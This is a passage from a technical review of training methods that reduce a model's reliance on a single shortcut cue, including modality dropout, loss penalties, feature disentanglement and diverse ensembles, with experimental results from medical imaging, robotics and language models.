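| Full CEPHALON | 0.899 |
| One arm and one head in use | 0.853 |
| No sensor dropout in training | 0.603 |

Kurosawa concludes that the training method contributed much more than the redundant parts. The numbers support this for a finished network. Kurosawa had also switched off random arms and heads during training, so running on one of each was not new for the network. But every arm and head still took part in training at some point. Training a network with only one of each from the start would show whether the redundancy had helped the original network learn.

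Sensor dropout alone was not enough either. The two simple networks had the same training but fell to chance under this noise, with AUCs of 0.512 and 0.502. Some other part of CEPHALON's design must have helped, such as the layers that process the channels before they reach the arms.

### Hiding vision from a robot

In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a two-armed robot that received camera images, a language instruction and the electric currents in its motors. During training, they estimated the model's dependence on each modality from its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to a layer's output. They hid the modality with the largest share of attention, at a rate that rose to 60% and returned to zero before training ended.

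The robot attempted six tasks, such as standing up a bottle and pulling out a plug, five times each. In some trials, the cameras had a 10% chance of dropping out each time the model planned its next movements.

| Training | All inputs available | Intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

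Targeted dropout clearly helped when vision was unreliable, although the results for single tasks are noisy. On the plug task, the model trained with it succeeded in three of five attempts with vision and all five with intermittent vision loss. It failed every attempt to close a zipper, even with all inputs available, while a model trained the ordinary way succeeded three times. Shikada and colleagues suggest that reducing dependence on vision may have made precise grasping harder, but their trials do not establish this.

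The poor result for random dropout does not show that choosing the dominant modality made the difference, because only the targeted version had a loss term that rewarded even attention across the modalities. This term had already balanced the attention before any hiding began. Attention shares also measure dependence imperfectly, because an earlier part of the network mixes image and language information, so attention to the "language" part can still draw on the cameras.

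### Making a cue unreliable

Hiding a cue at random teaches a model to manage without it, but doesn't teach the model to rely less on the cue when it is present. If the drain is visible in 80% of the training images and always indicates the correct answer in those, a model can learn to follow the drain whenever it is visible and use the lung edge otherwise. That model passes a deletion test but fails on a ward where the drain indicates the wrong answer.

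An alternative, called decorrelation, keeps the cue visible but breaks its link with the label. For the drain, a developer could add images of healthy patients with drains and of untreated pneumothorax patients. Park and colleagues tested when in training this has to happen. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise four shapes, each usually covered with its own texture. After ordinary training, the network named the right shape in only 5.6% of images in which shape and texture conflicted. When training began with randomly textured shapes, its accuracy on those conflicting images was 81.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 89.4% to 87.7%.

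Making the training images harder to see, while leaving the texture a perfect predictor, did not have the same effect. In Park and colleagues' tests on photographs, classifiers trained on these degraded images were right in 5.6% of conflicts, compared with 56.9% for classifiers trained on images whose texture matched the object only at chance. Overall accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Two classifiers built on the same image network were both about 89% accurate on ordinary images, but the one trained with textures that matched half the time was right in 72.5% of conflicts, while the one trained on degraded images was right in 3.7%.

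As the previous section described, later training on data with a strong texture shortcut quickly undoes this benefit. After 48 passes, every network trained from start to finish followed the texture whenever the cues conflicted. A developer therefore has to keep the cue unreliable through all later training. Ending the hiding early may carry a similar risk. In the robot experiment with random dropout, vision's share of attention returned to 95% by the end of training, after the hiding rate had fallen to zero. With targeted dropout it stayed at 37%, perhaps because the extra loss term was still active.

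### What to hide, how often and what to put in its place

The developer should hide every trace of a cue at the same time. If a clinical note mentions the drain, masking the drain only on the X-ray still lets the model use the note as a shortcut.

A higher hiding rate usually gives more protection when inputs are missing, but lowers accuracy more when they are all present. *AffectVerse* (2026), which describes a multimodal emotion recognition system, measured both effects. Without hiding, the score fell by 5.12 points when a modality was missing. A hiding rate of 15% reduced this drop to about 1.9 points, but lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57 points. A rate of 30% reduced the drop to 0.66 points, but lowered the score on complete inputs by 1.95.

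Hiding cues at high rates during training still leaves a model somewhat vulnerable to missing inputs. *MuteBench* (2026), which compares models on incomplete data, tested Maestro, a model trained with hiding rates of up to 40%. Its AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.864 when half of its modalities were missing. Van der Maaten and colleagues suggest matching each sensor's hiding rate to how often it fails, if the developer knows this.

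The number of cues also affects how often the model sees only one. If training hides each of three cues independently with 20% probability, about 51% of examples keep all three and 10% keep only one. With ten cues and the same probability, only 11% of examples keep all ten, and about four in a million keep just one, so the model is almost never trained to answer from a single cue. To include more single-cue examples, a developer can first randomly draw how many cues to keep and then choose which ones.

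The hidden input also has to be replaced with something. *Knockout* (2024) compared three placeholders in a tumour-outlining task that used brain scans with pixel values between 0 and 1. The average image worked best, and a blank image of zeros generally did better than one of −1s. An image of −1s is easy to tell apart from a real scan, but values so far outside the normal range may make training unstable.

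*PRIME* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used learned placeholders for hidden modalities, which depend on the patient's other data. Replacing these placeholders with zeros during pretraining lowered the AUC for predicting cancer recurrence from 0.629 to 0.595, even on complete inputs. Hiding modalities again while adapting the model to each task changed the AUC on complete inputs from 0.689 to 0.679 for mortality and from 0.629 to 0.622 for recurrence. All these differences are small compared with the standard deviation between cancer types, which was about 0.1.

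A placeholder can become a shortcut. If a developer covers drains with a black rectangle and leaves images without drains untouched, the rectangle predicts pneumothorax just as well as the drain did. Images without drains therefore need rectangles of the same sizes, in the same places and equally often.

When an input is missing from the original data, its absence can also reveal the answer, since doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. In two of their three tasks, Nizam and colleagues used different placeholders for inputs missing from the data and inputs hidden during training. This lets a model tell them apart, but it also means that what the model learns from hidden inputs may not carry over fully to missing ones.

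### Cues that need each other

Hiding cues at random makes it harder for a model to learn any rule that needs several cues at once. If training hides each cue with probability p, a combination of k cues stays intact with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is 20%, a single cue remains in 80% of examples, a pair in 64% and a group of four in 41%. Lengerich and colleagues proved that the learning signal for a combination shrinks by the same factor. This helps when the combination is a coincidence in the training data, or when the model would otherwise need all the cues before giving a diagnosis, but it does harm when the answer depends on the combination.

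More data does not remove this bias, because hiding cues changes the examples themselves. Replacing each hidden cue with a placeholder that the model can recognise may reduce the bias, since a flexible network could then learn separate rules for complete and incomplete inputs.

The best dropout rate therefore depends on the task. Lengerich and colleagues added an extra class to a collection of newsgroup posts and made it depend on one, two or three new features together. As the number of features rose from one to three, the best dropout rate fell from 37.5% to 25% to 12.5%. On data about bicycle hire in New York, where demand depends on combinations of the hour, the day and the week, the best rate was zero.

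## Penalties that discourage dependence on one cue

Hiding cues changes the examples a model trains on. A developer can also leave the examples as they are and add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty.

The strength λ determines how much prediction loss can rise in exchange for a lower penalty. Some methods penalize large model outputs and don't require a list of cues. Others penalize the effect of corrupting one input, or the overlap between the model's internal representations of two cues, so the developer has to know which input to corrupt or which cues to compare.

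### Spectral decoupling

Spectral decoupling, the remedy proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, penalises the square of the logit:

loss = log(1 + e^(−u)) + (λ/2) × u².

Here u is the logit, which is positive when it favors the right answer. Without the penalty, a larger u always lowers the loss, so the network can keep strengthening the first cue it learned. With the penalty, the loss is lowest where λu = 1/(1 + e^u). For λ = 0.1, this is a logit of 1.63, or an 84% probability for the right answer. Training would now push down the logit of 4 that the drain produced in the earlier example.

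Every training example has the same target logit, 1.63. In a linearised network with ordinary weight decay, the learning signal for one example depends on the signals for the others because the examples share features. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this dependence cancels out under the logit penalty. An example on which the dominant cue is weak or wrong is therefore still pulled towards the target, and the network has to use something else in the example to reach it. The proof concerns the logits and does not show whether the network uses a second cue or memorised noise.

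In the demonstration with points in a plane, the penalty made the network use the vertical axis, which it had ignored. The horizontal axis separated the classes perfectly, but relying on it alone probably produced small logits for points near the gap and large ones for points far away, so the network needed the vertical axis to make the logits more even.

The penalty has no such effect when one cue alone gives every example the target logit. Suppose again that the drain and the lung edge are both always right, with values of ±10 and ±1, and that a linear model gives them weights a and b. If the model has learned only the drain, with a = 0.163, every logit is 1.63, so the slope of the loss and the gradient for b are both zero. Starting both weights at zero does not help either, because every training step changes a and b in the ratio 10 to 1. The drain ends up with 100/101 of the prediction,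 as it did without the penalty. Spectral decoupling therefore works only if the dominant cue is sometimes wrong, or at least varies in strength.

The main experiment met this condition. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The digit's colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 67.1% with IRM, which has the extra requirement of environment labels. A network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%.

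A test using colour alone showed how the penalty had helped. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. The ordinary network's confidence in these answers was almost total, while the penalised network's was much lower, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh the colour when both were present. Spectral decoupling had thus led the network to use shape as well as colour. IRM scored 49.6%, close to chance, because it had learned not to use colour. The researchers tuned every method on the test environment, which weakens the experiment because a developer would not normally have images with the colours reversed.

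They also trained networks to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training data. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version of the penalty pulled the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero, with a separate value and strength for each class, so it had four settings to tune. A method that used group labels in training reached 88% on the worst group.

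### MSCR and the difference between redundancy and synergy

When the cues arrive as separate modalities, a penalty can target the model's dependence on each one. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, measure this dependence by swapping one modality's representations between examples and recording how far the prediction moves, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. For two modalities with sensitivities s₁ and s₂, their first penalty is a smooth version of the larger one:

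dominance penalty = (1/10) × ln(e^(10s₁) + e^(10s₂)).

If the sensitivities are 0.4 and 0.1, about 95% of the penalty's gradient falls on the first. The second penalty compares the joint prediction with the average of the predictions from each modality alone:

synergy penalty = max(0, m + joint loss − loss of the average prediction).

The margin m is about 0.05. If sound alone and video alone each give the right answer a probability of 60%, the joint prediction has to give it at least 63% to avoid the penalty.

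Finally, a gate multiplies both penalties by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the loss of the better single modality. With one of the published settings, the number is 0.004 if the better modality alone gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and 0.89 if that probability is 20%.

The gate shows that MSCR is designed for synergy, not redundancy. Redundancy is possible on examples where sound and video would each be enough, but the gate almost switches the penalties off on those examples. A model could follow the video alone on all of them with almost no penalty. MSCR keeps the terms of an older method, MCR, which makes the modalities compete for influence on the prediction. But balanced influence doesn't imply redundancy, since a model that needs both modalities together is balanced too.

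MSCR was 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than MCR in all nine settings tested, which covered emotions, events, actions and opinions in video. It also did better on examples that all the single-modality predictors got wrong. On one emotion dataset, MSCR's joint prediction was right in 18.4% of these cases, compared with 10.1% for MCR's.

Such recoveries can occur without synergy. In the earlier example of the brown dog on grass, two models were both wrong and their average was right, although neither needed the other to interpret its cue. A low synergy penalty can also occur without synergy, since two independent cues that each give a probability of 60% combine to 69% by simple pooling. More direct evidence comes from a measure that divides the model's output between separate modalities and their interactions. The interactions' share rose from 5.2% to 10.3% on the emotion dataset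 with stronger encoders, so about nine-tenths still came from the modalities separately. Chen and colleagues did not report accuracy with a modality missing, the result that would bear on redundancy.

### Evidence-gated regularisation for robots

*Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to rewarding redundancy. It describes a robot reaching into a shelf for a target that its head camera and one wrist camera can both see at first. When someone places the target deeper in the shelf, a board blocks the head camera's view and the robot stops, even though the wrist camera still shows everything it needs. In another case, the robot uses its head camera to drive while its wrist cameras show only the floor, and an unfamiliar object on the floor makes it stall.

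Their method gives each sensor an evidence score E at every moment. For a camera, the score depends on how much of the view the relevant objects fill, divided by the score of the best camera. Two penalties then apply:

invariance penalty = w₁ × (output with all sensors − output with this sensor corrupted)²

sufficiency penalty = w₂ × (output with all sensors − output with only this sensor intact)².

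The weight w₁ rises from 0 to 1 as E falls from 0.2 to 0, and w₂ rises from 0 to 1 as E rises from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the target fills 4% of the head camera's view, 3% of the right wrist camera's and none of the left's. Their scores E are 1, 0.75 and 0. Training penalises the policy if its output changes when the left camera is corrupted or when only the head camera is intact. The sufficiency penalty also applies to the right camera, at half weight. The two penalties are trainable forms of the deletion and isolation tests, and a kind of consistency training. When two sensors have high scores, the sufficiency penalty encourages the policy to be able to act on either one alone.

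The researchers tested the method in simulation on 36 manipulation skills, with 20 attempts at each. The table gives the average success rates.

| Training | All cameras intact | Useless camera corrupted | Only one useful camera intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5% | 9.4% | 2.8% |
| Random modality dropout | 7.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Evidence-gated | 16.4% | 16.5% | 6.1% |

Evidence-gated training's gains over ordinary training were statistically significant with corrupted cameras, but not with all cameras intact. On 11 navigation skills, both methods had success rates a little over 40% with intact cameras. Corrupting the wrist cameras reduced the rate to 15.5% after ordinary training and 37.3% after evidence-gated training. Random dropout did no better than ordinary training in any of these tests. It treats every sensor alike at every moment, so it also hides cameras that the robot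 needs.

The method worked better on a real robot with two arms. With unfamiliar objects in view, it raised the number of successes from 12 to 34 out of 40, and with only one useful camera intact, from 10 to 29. On a second robot, which used touch sensors, successes with unfamiliar objects rose only from 11 to 14 out of 20, which could be chance. The researchers did not compare the method with random dropout on the real robots.

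The simulation tests used the same evidence score as training to determine which cameras were useful, which gave the method an advantage. Someone also has to define the score. Yang and colleagues needed outlines of the relevant objects in every training image, and they note that the approach does not cover tasks where nobody can specify the relevant signals beforehand. On chest X-rays, a score carelessly based on visible area would rank a chest drain above the hairline edge of the lung, and training would then teach the model that the drain is sufficient evidence.

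### Attention, attribution and the feature sieve

Another approach is to estimate each cue's share of the answer and penalise shares that are too unequal. If the shares add up to 1, the sum of their squares measures how concentrated they are. For a linear model, random deletion already adds such a term to the loss.

In a deep network, the shares are only estimates, and training can make them more even without changing how much the model depends on each cue. In the 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that text classifiers could often give nearly the same prediction with very different attention weights. A penalty on attention could therefore even out the weights and leave the model just as dependent on one cue. Shikada and colleagues combined their term for even attention with hiding, so their robot trials don't show what the term achieved alone.

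The slope of the predicted probability can also understate how much a model depends on a cue. If a logit depends on the cue with weight w, this slope is p(1 − p) × w, which is 0.25w when p is 50% but only 0.018w when p is 98.2%. A model that follows the drain with great confidence would therefore seem to depend on it very little. Using the slope of the logit avoids this problem.

Penalising slopes is more useful when the developer can identify the cue to exclude. In the 2017 paper *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez marked the parts of each input that should not matter and penalised the squared slopes there. They tested this on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade revealed the label during training. The penalised network learned the digits instead of the patch. This method excludes the marked cue but does not spread reliance across the remaining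 ones.

The feature sieve, which Tiwari and Shenoy introduced in 2023, needs no marks. It attaches a small extra classifier to an early layer of the network and alternates two steps. First, the extra classifier learns to predict the label from that layer. Then the early layers change so that its output becomes uniform, by minimising

forgetting loss = −(1/K) × (log q₁ + … + log q_K),

where q₁ to q_K are the probabilities it gives to the K classes. This erases whatever was easy to extract, and the later layers have to use something more complex. Tiwari and Shenoy reported a relative gain of 11.4% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify, and 3.2% on a test of recognising actions in unusual settings.

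The sieve assumes that simple cues are bad ones. The drain is a bad cue, but in other datasets the simplest cue may be the legitimate one. Even when the assumption is right, the network may replace one simple cue with one complex cue and still depend on a single cue.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

These methods fail mainly by replacing one shortcut with another, and this happens even in a linear model. In an example from Khani and Liang, the model has to learn y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the data also contain two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and y is 2. The solution with the smallest weights gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each. If a developer removes s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ rise to 1. Because s₁ contains −3z₂, the model's effective weight on z₂ moves from −2 to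 −3, further from the correct value of 2.

The effect was small in their lipstick detector. Removing hair colour lowered its accuracy from 83.9% to 83.5%, and from 68.5% to 66.7% when the information about earrings was most misleading.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found the same problem in image networks in their 2023 paper *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They made pictures of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object usually matched the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these shortcuts often increased reliance on the other.

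Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two shortcuts in six tasks for BERT, an early language model. One was a telltale word or number. The other was an overlap between the two texts or number sequences that the model had to compare. They then applied three debiasing methods against the first shortcut only, as if nobody knew about the second:

- Reweighting gives each example a weight proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that a model using only the known shortcut gives to the right answer. An example with p = 0.95 counts a tenth as much as one with p = 0.5.
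- Product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of the shortcut model during training, so the main model gains little by learning what the shortcut already explains.
- Confidence regularisation trains the model to be less certain on examples that the shortcut gets right.

The table shows how often the model's answers followed the hidden shortcut in five of the tasks. A value of 0.5 means the shortcut had no influence. The last column gives the original model's accuracy on data without shortcuts.

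| Task | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Original accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 94.5% |
| Compare two sums | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 83.0% |
| Test divisibility of sums | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 49.9% |
| Logical inference | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Commonsense inference | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 50.2% |

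Reweighting and product of experts almost eliminated the influence of the known shortcut in every task, so a developer who tested only that shortcut would have thought the methods had worked. On the two tasks that BERT could not learn, they shifted its reliance almost entirely to the hidden shortcut, which makes sense because that was the only other cue it could use. But reweighting also caused a large shift to the hidden shortcut in logical inference, even though BERT could do that task perfectly. Confidence regularisation caused the smallest shifts, but it left more of the known shortcut's influence in place, and when the task was comparing two numbers, it lowered accuracy without shortcuts from 94.5% to 85.5%.

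The mechanism does not depend on the models being old or the shortcuts being artificial. Suppressing one shortcut ends the gradient starvation of every remaining cue, including other shortcuts. A penalty against relying on the chest drain could likewise leave a network relying on the edges of the X-ray.

### Recent penalties against a named shortcut

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to predict when a penalty will help. He trained two linear classifiers, or probes, on a language model's internal representation, one to detect the right answer and one to detect the shortcut. He measured how closely the probes' directions aligned, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and added a penalty on this alignment with a strength of 0.1. The two small models he used were Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B,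 and the shortcut matched the label in 99% of the training examples.

| Shortcut | Llama, accuracy without the shortcut's help | Gemma, accuracy without the shortcut's help |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 69.6% → 79.6% | 61.2% → 71.2% |
| Words shared by two sentences | 80.2% → 90.2% | 81.3% → 91.3% |
| Speaker's name before the text | 86.0% → 85.8% | 88.2% → 88.0% |

Singh's explanation for the third result is that there was nothing to penalise, because the directions for the speaker's name and the right answer were already almost unrelated, with an alignment below 0.01. Yet Llama still lost 14 points of accuracy when the name was absent, so a model with low alignment can still depend on the shortcut. The gains also need replication, because all four are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be a strange coincidence in six separate comparisons.

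The evidence from medical images is stronger. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. They split each network's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for sex, and penalised statistical dependence between the parts. They also trained networks to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. For comparison, they tried rebalancing, a form of decorrelation that repeats the rare combinations in the training data. The table gives AUCs on test images in which the correlation was reversed.

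| Training | Pleural effusion | Drusen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Rebalancing and distance-correlation penalty | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 0.85 | 0.97 |

By itself, the distance-correlation penalty did almost nothing for pleural effusion. One reason may be that it conflicts with the data. If the diagnosis and the patient's sex match in 95% of balanced training examples, their correlation is 0.9, so two parts that each represent their own label accurately must be dependent. Rebalancing removes this conflict. The mutual-information penalty faces the same conflict but worked without rebalancing, perhaps because its training schedule included many more updates.

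For pleural effusion, adding a penalty to rebalancing raised the AUC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. However, the penalty removed more information about sex from the diagnostic part of the representation. A simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from that part with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after rebalancing with the penalty. For drusen, the combination also improved the diagnosis and made it much more consistent between runs.

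### Choosing a penalty and its strength

The choice depends on what the developer knows about the cues. If a shortcut is known and labelled, rebalancing is the first thing to try, followed by a dependence penalty if tests still show reliance on the shortcut. If several legitimate cues arrive in separate inputs, a sufficiency penalty on each is the most direct way to train for redundancy. MSCR suits tasks where the answer depends on a combination of cues. Spectral decoupling adds little computation and is an option when nobody can list the cues, provided the dominant one sometimes fails. Penalties can also make several models differ from one another, although *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports no gain from this over random ensembles of language models.

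For spectral decoupling, the strength follows from the confidence the developer is willing to allow. A target probability p requires

λ = (1 − p) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is 0.046 for 90% and 0.002 for 99%. Because the penalty limits confidence even on easy cases, the probabilities need recalibrating after training. Other penalties have no such formula, and published strengths don't transfer between methods because the penalties are in different units.

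A developer therefore has to try several strengths, starting from zero. Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them. In the hair-colour experiment, it would have led the developer to use no penalty, because the penalty lowered average accuracy by 3 points even though it doubled accuracy on the worst group. It is better to choose the strength that gives the highest minimum accuracy across the deletion, isolation and conflict tests, with a limit on how much ordinary accuracy may fall. The developer should run these tests on every listed cue, not only the penalised one. It also helps to leave one known shortcut out of the penalty on purpose, as Ravichander and colleagues did. If reliance on that shortcut rises with λ, the model is probably also relying more on shortcuts that nobody has listed.

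## Training several models on different cues and combining them

A developer can also train several models, or several output heads on one shared network, to fit the same data in different ways. The developer then averages their answers, selects the one that works best in the new setting, or trains one new model to imitate their combined output (distillation). Averaging spreads reliance only if the models use different cues, and ordinary training often leads them all to rely on the same cue.

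### Why plain ensembles can share a cue

The simplest ensemble is the same network trained several times from different random starting weights. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested how much variety this produces. Its images were collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph, and any of the four was enough to predict the label in training. The researchers trained 32 networks and tested them on collages in which only one of the four parts predicted the label. All 32 relied on the digit and did no better than chance when the label depended on another part. A new random start doesn't change which cue is simplest, so each network learns that same cue and little training signal is left for learning the others.

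Training runs are more likely to differ when the shortcut is about as hard to learn as the intended cue. Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, varied this difficulty by placing black digits on photographs. Each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone identified the digit, but larger sets were harder to memorise. For testing, Hidayat shuffled the sets among the digits. With four backgrounds per digit, averaging eight small networks raised accuracy from a single network's 37.5% to 42.1%. With eight backgrounds, averaging raised it from 71.3% to 88.4%. With 32 or more, a single network already exceeded 91%, so there was little room for improvement.

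With eight backgrounds, the share of answers that matched the background fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the average of eight. The 16.3% and the accuracy of 88.4% add up to more than 100%, so the shuffling must have left some digits on their original backgrounds, where a correct answer also matches the background. Part of the 16.3% therefore doesn't reflect reliance on the shortcut. Hidayat also points out that the fall may come from disagreements cancelling out in the average, without any single network relying less on the background.

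These results used squared error as the training loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the largest gain from averaging was only 5.3 points. A larger single model could also do better than an ensemble. With 16 backgrounds per digit, one network with 369,000 weights was 25.4 points more accurate than two averaged networks with 349,000 weights between them, although the margin of error was wide (7.4 to 42.5 points). But with eight backgrounds, the same large network was right only 26.6% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a network with 62,000 weights, probably because the larger one could memorise more backgrounds.

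### Penalising aligned gradients

To make the models differ, Teney and colleagues train them together and penalise pairs whose answers respond to the same changes in the input. A model's input gradient measures how much its top score changes when each part of the input changes slightly. At every training example, the method takes the dot product of each pair's gradients:

total loss = sum of prediction losses + λ × sum over pairs and examples of (gradient of model i · gradient of model j).

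If the models share a network that extracts features, the method uses gradients with respect to those features instead of the raw pixels.

Suppose two linear models can use two equally good cues, A and B. If both models give A a weight of 1 and ignore B, the dot product of their weights is 1. If each gives both cues a weight of 0.5, it is 0.5. If one model uses only A and the other only B, it is 0. The penalty therefore spreads reliance across the collection but pushes each model towards depending on a single cue.

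On the collages, a network that did well on one block usually did poorly on the others. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection.

| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 plain networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
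| 96 networks with the gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large logits within a single model, left the networks at chance on every cue except the digit. This is expected when the dominant cue always predicts the label correctly in training.

The gains on photographs were smaller. In one test, networks had to recognise activities such as climbing in places not seen in training. The penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 networks from 64.9% to 67.1%, and the accuracy of all 64 averaged together from 63.1% to 66.1%. The best network trained with spectral decoupling did almost as well, at 67.0%. On a standard test of recognising objects in unfamiliar visual styles, the best network improved from 82.9% to 84.2%, but averaging the networks gave 82.5%, slightly less than one picked at random.

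Teney and colleagues chose the best network by its test results, so its figures assume perfect selection. They argue that selection needs information from outside the training data, such as a few labelled examples from the new setting, because every model in the collection fits the training data. To check that their choice was not luck, they applied the best network from one of the visual-style tests to a different dataset, where its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best plain network.

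### Penalising shared information between heads

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use unlabelled data from the setting where the model will work. Their method, DivDis, trains several heads on one shared network and then keeps one:

1. Train every head on the labelled data in the usual way.
2. On the unlabelled data, penalise the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
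3. Penalise any head whose overall mix of answers is far from the expected mix, so that it cannot satisfy step 2 by always giving the same answer.
4. After training, rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, and have a person label the top few, usually 16.
5. Keep the head with the highest accuracy on those examples.

The training loss is

loss = sum of prediction losses + λ₁ × sum over pairs of I + λ₂ × sum over heads of D,

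where D is the distance between a head's mix of answers and the expected mix, and

I = sum over answers a and b of p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))].

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled examples on which one head answers a and the other answers b. Lee and colleagues penalised mutual information rather than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another one relies on the same cue, and mutual information is high in that case too.

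The motivating example is the chest drain. Suppose half of the unlabelled X-rays show a pneumothorax, and half of the patients with a pneumothorax and half of those without one have a drain. If one head relies on the drain and the other on the lung, their predictions are independent and the mutual information is 0. If both rely on the drain, it is 1 bit. The penalty therefore pushes the heads to use different cues, and a few labelled X-rays of untreated patients show which head to keep.

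The penalty is less suitable for redundant cues. Two cues that are each right in 90% of patients, with independent errors, agree in 82% of them, so the answers of two heads that use them share 0.32 bits of mutual information. A strong penalty would push at least one head away from its cue, even though both cues are good. Redundant cues should be independent once the true diagnosis is fixed, but DivDis trains the heads to give answers that are independent overall. DivDis is therefore better at separating the drain from the lung than at training one head on the lung edge and another on the missing lung markings.

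On a set of bird photographs where the background always matched the type of bird in training, DivDis correctly classified 82.4% of the hardest group of test images. An ensemble of two plain networks scored 34.8%. Choosing the better of the two networks, with the same kind of labels DivDis uses to choose a head, raised this only to 36.0%, so labels helped only when training had already produced a good head to choose. On the digit-and-photograph task from the research on simplicity bias, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy where ordinary training was at chance, and a single label was enough to select the better head.

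DivDis did worse on photographs of celebrities in which the shortcut was only partly reliable. Its accuracy on the hardest group was 55.0%, while a method that gives more weight to misclassified examples reached 81.1%. But that method needed group labels to tune its settings and fell to 40.6% without them. DivDis's accuracy also depends on the number of heads. On Teney and colleagues' collages, it reached 75.1% on house numbers and 66.1% on clothing with four heads, but only 66.5% and 62.5% with two. It also used unlabelled collages in which the four blocks no longer agreed, which the gradient penalty does not need.

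### Removing what the last model learned

Another approach trains one model at a time and blocks each new one from reusing the main directions of its predecessors. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* does this with singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into directions ranked by strength. After each round of training, the method stores the three strongest input directions of every matrix. It then restarts training from new weights and removes the part of each update that lies along any stored direction:

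new update = update × (I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of V are the stored directions and I is the identity matrix.

On the digit-and-photograph task, the networks from the first rounds relied on the digit. Replacing it with the other class's digit reversed nearly all their answers, while replacing the photograph had almost no effect. In later rounds, replacing the photograph caused errors in more than 60% of cases. Error on ordinary validation images also rose, because the method had removed so much of the digit's signal that the networks had to use the photograph, which was the harder cue.

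The method's benefit did not carry over to larger image networks. A simple classifier using features from ensembles built by removing directions reached 30.4% accuracy on a new task, compared with 29.8% for plain ensembles. This is probably because different directions can carry the same information. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on a cue and an irrelevant pixel are perpendicular, yet both use the cue equally. Models can also satisfy the gradient penalty while relying on the same cue.

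Directly penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations worked better on images, raising accuracy to 35.7%. It failed on language models, where the representations became less similar but the gradients of the prediction loss stayed as similar as before. This suggests that the models still computed much the same function.

### Competing hypotheses about a goal

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the video game in which agents had learned to run right instead of getting the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then placed the coins at random and gave the agent no further reward information.

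ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) collected images from the first 50 steps of 50 new levels. It compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions.

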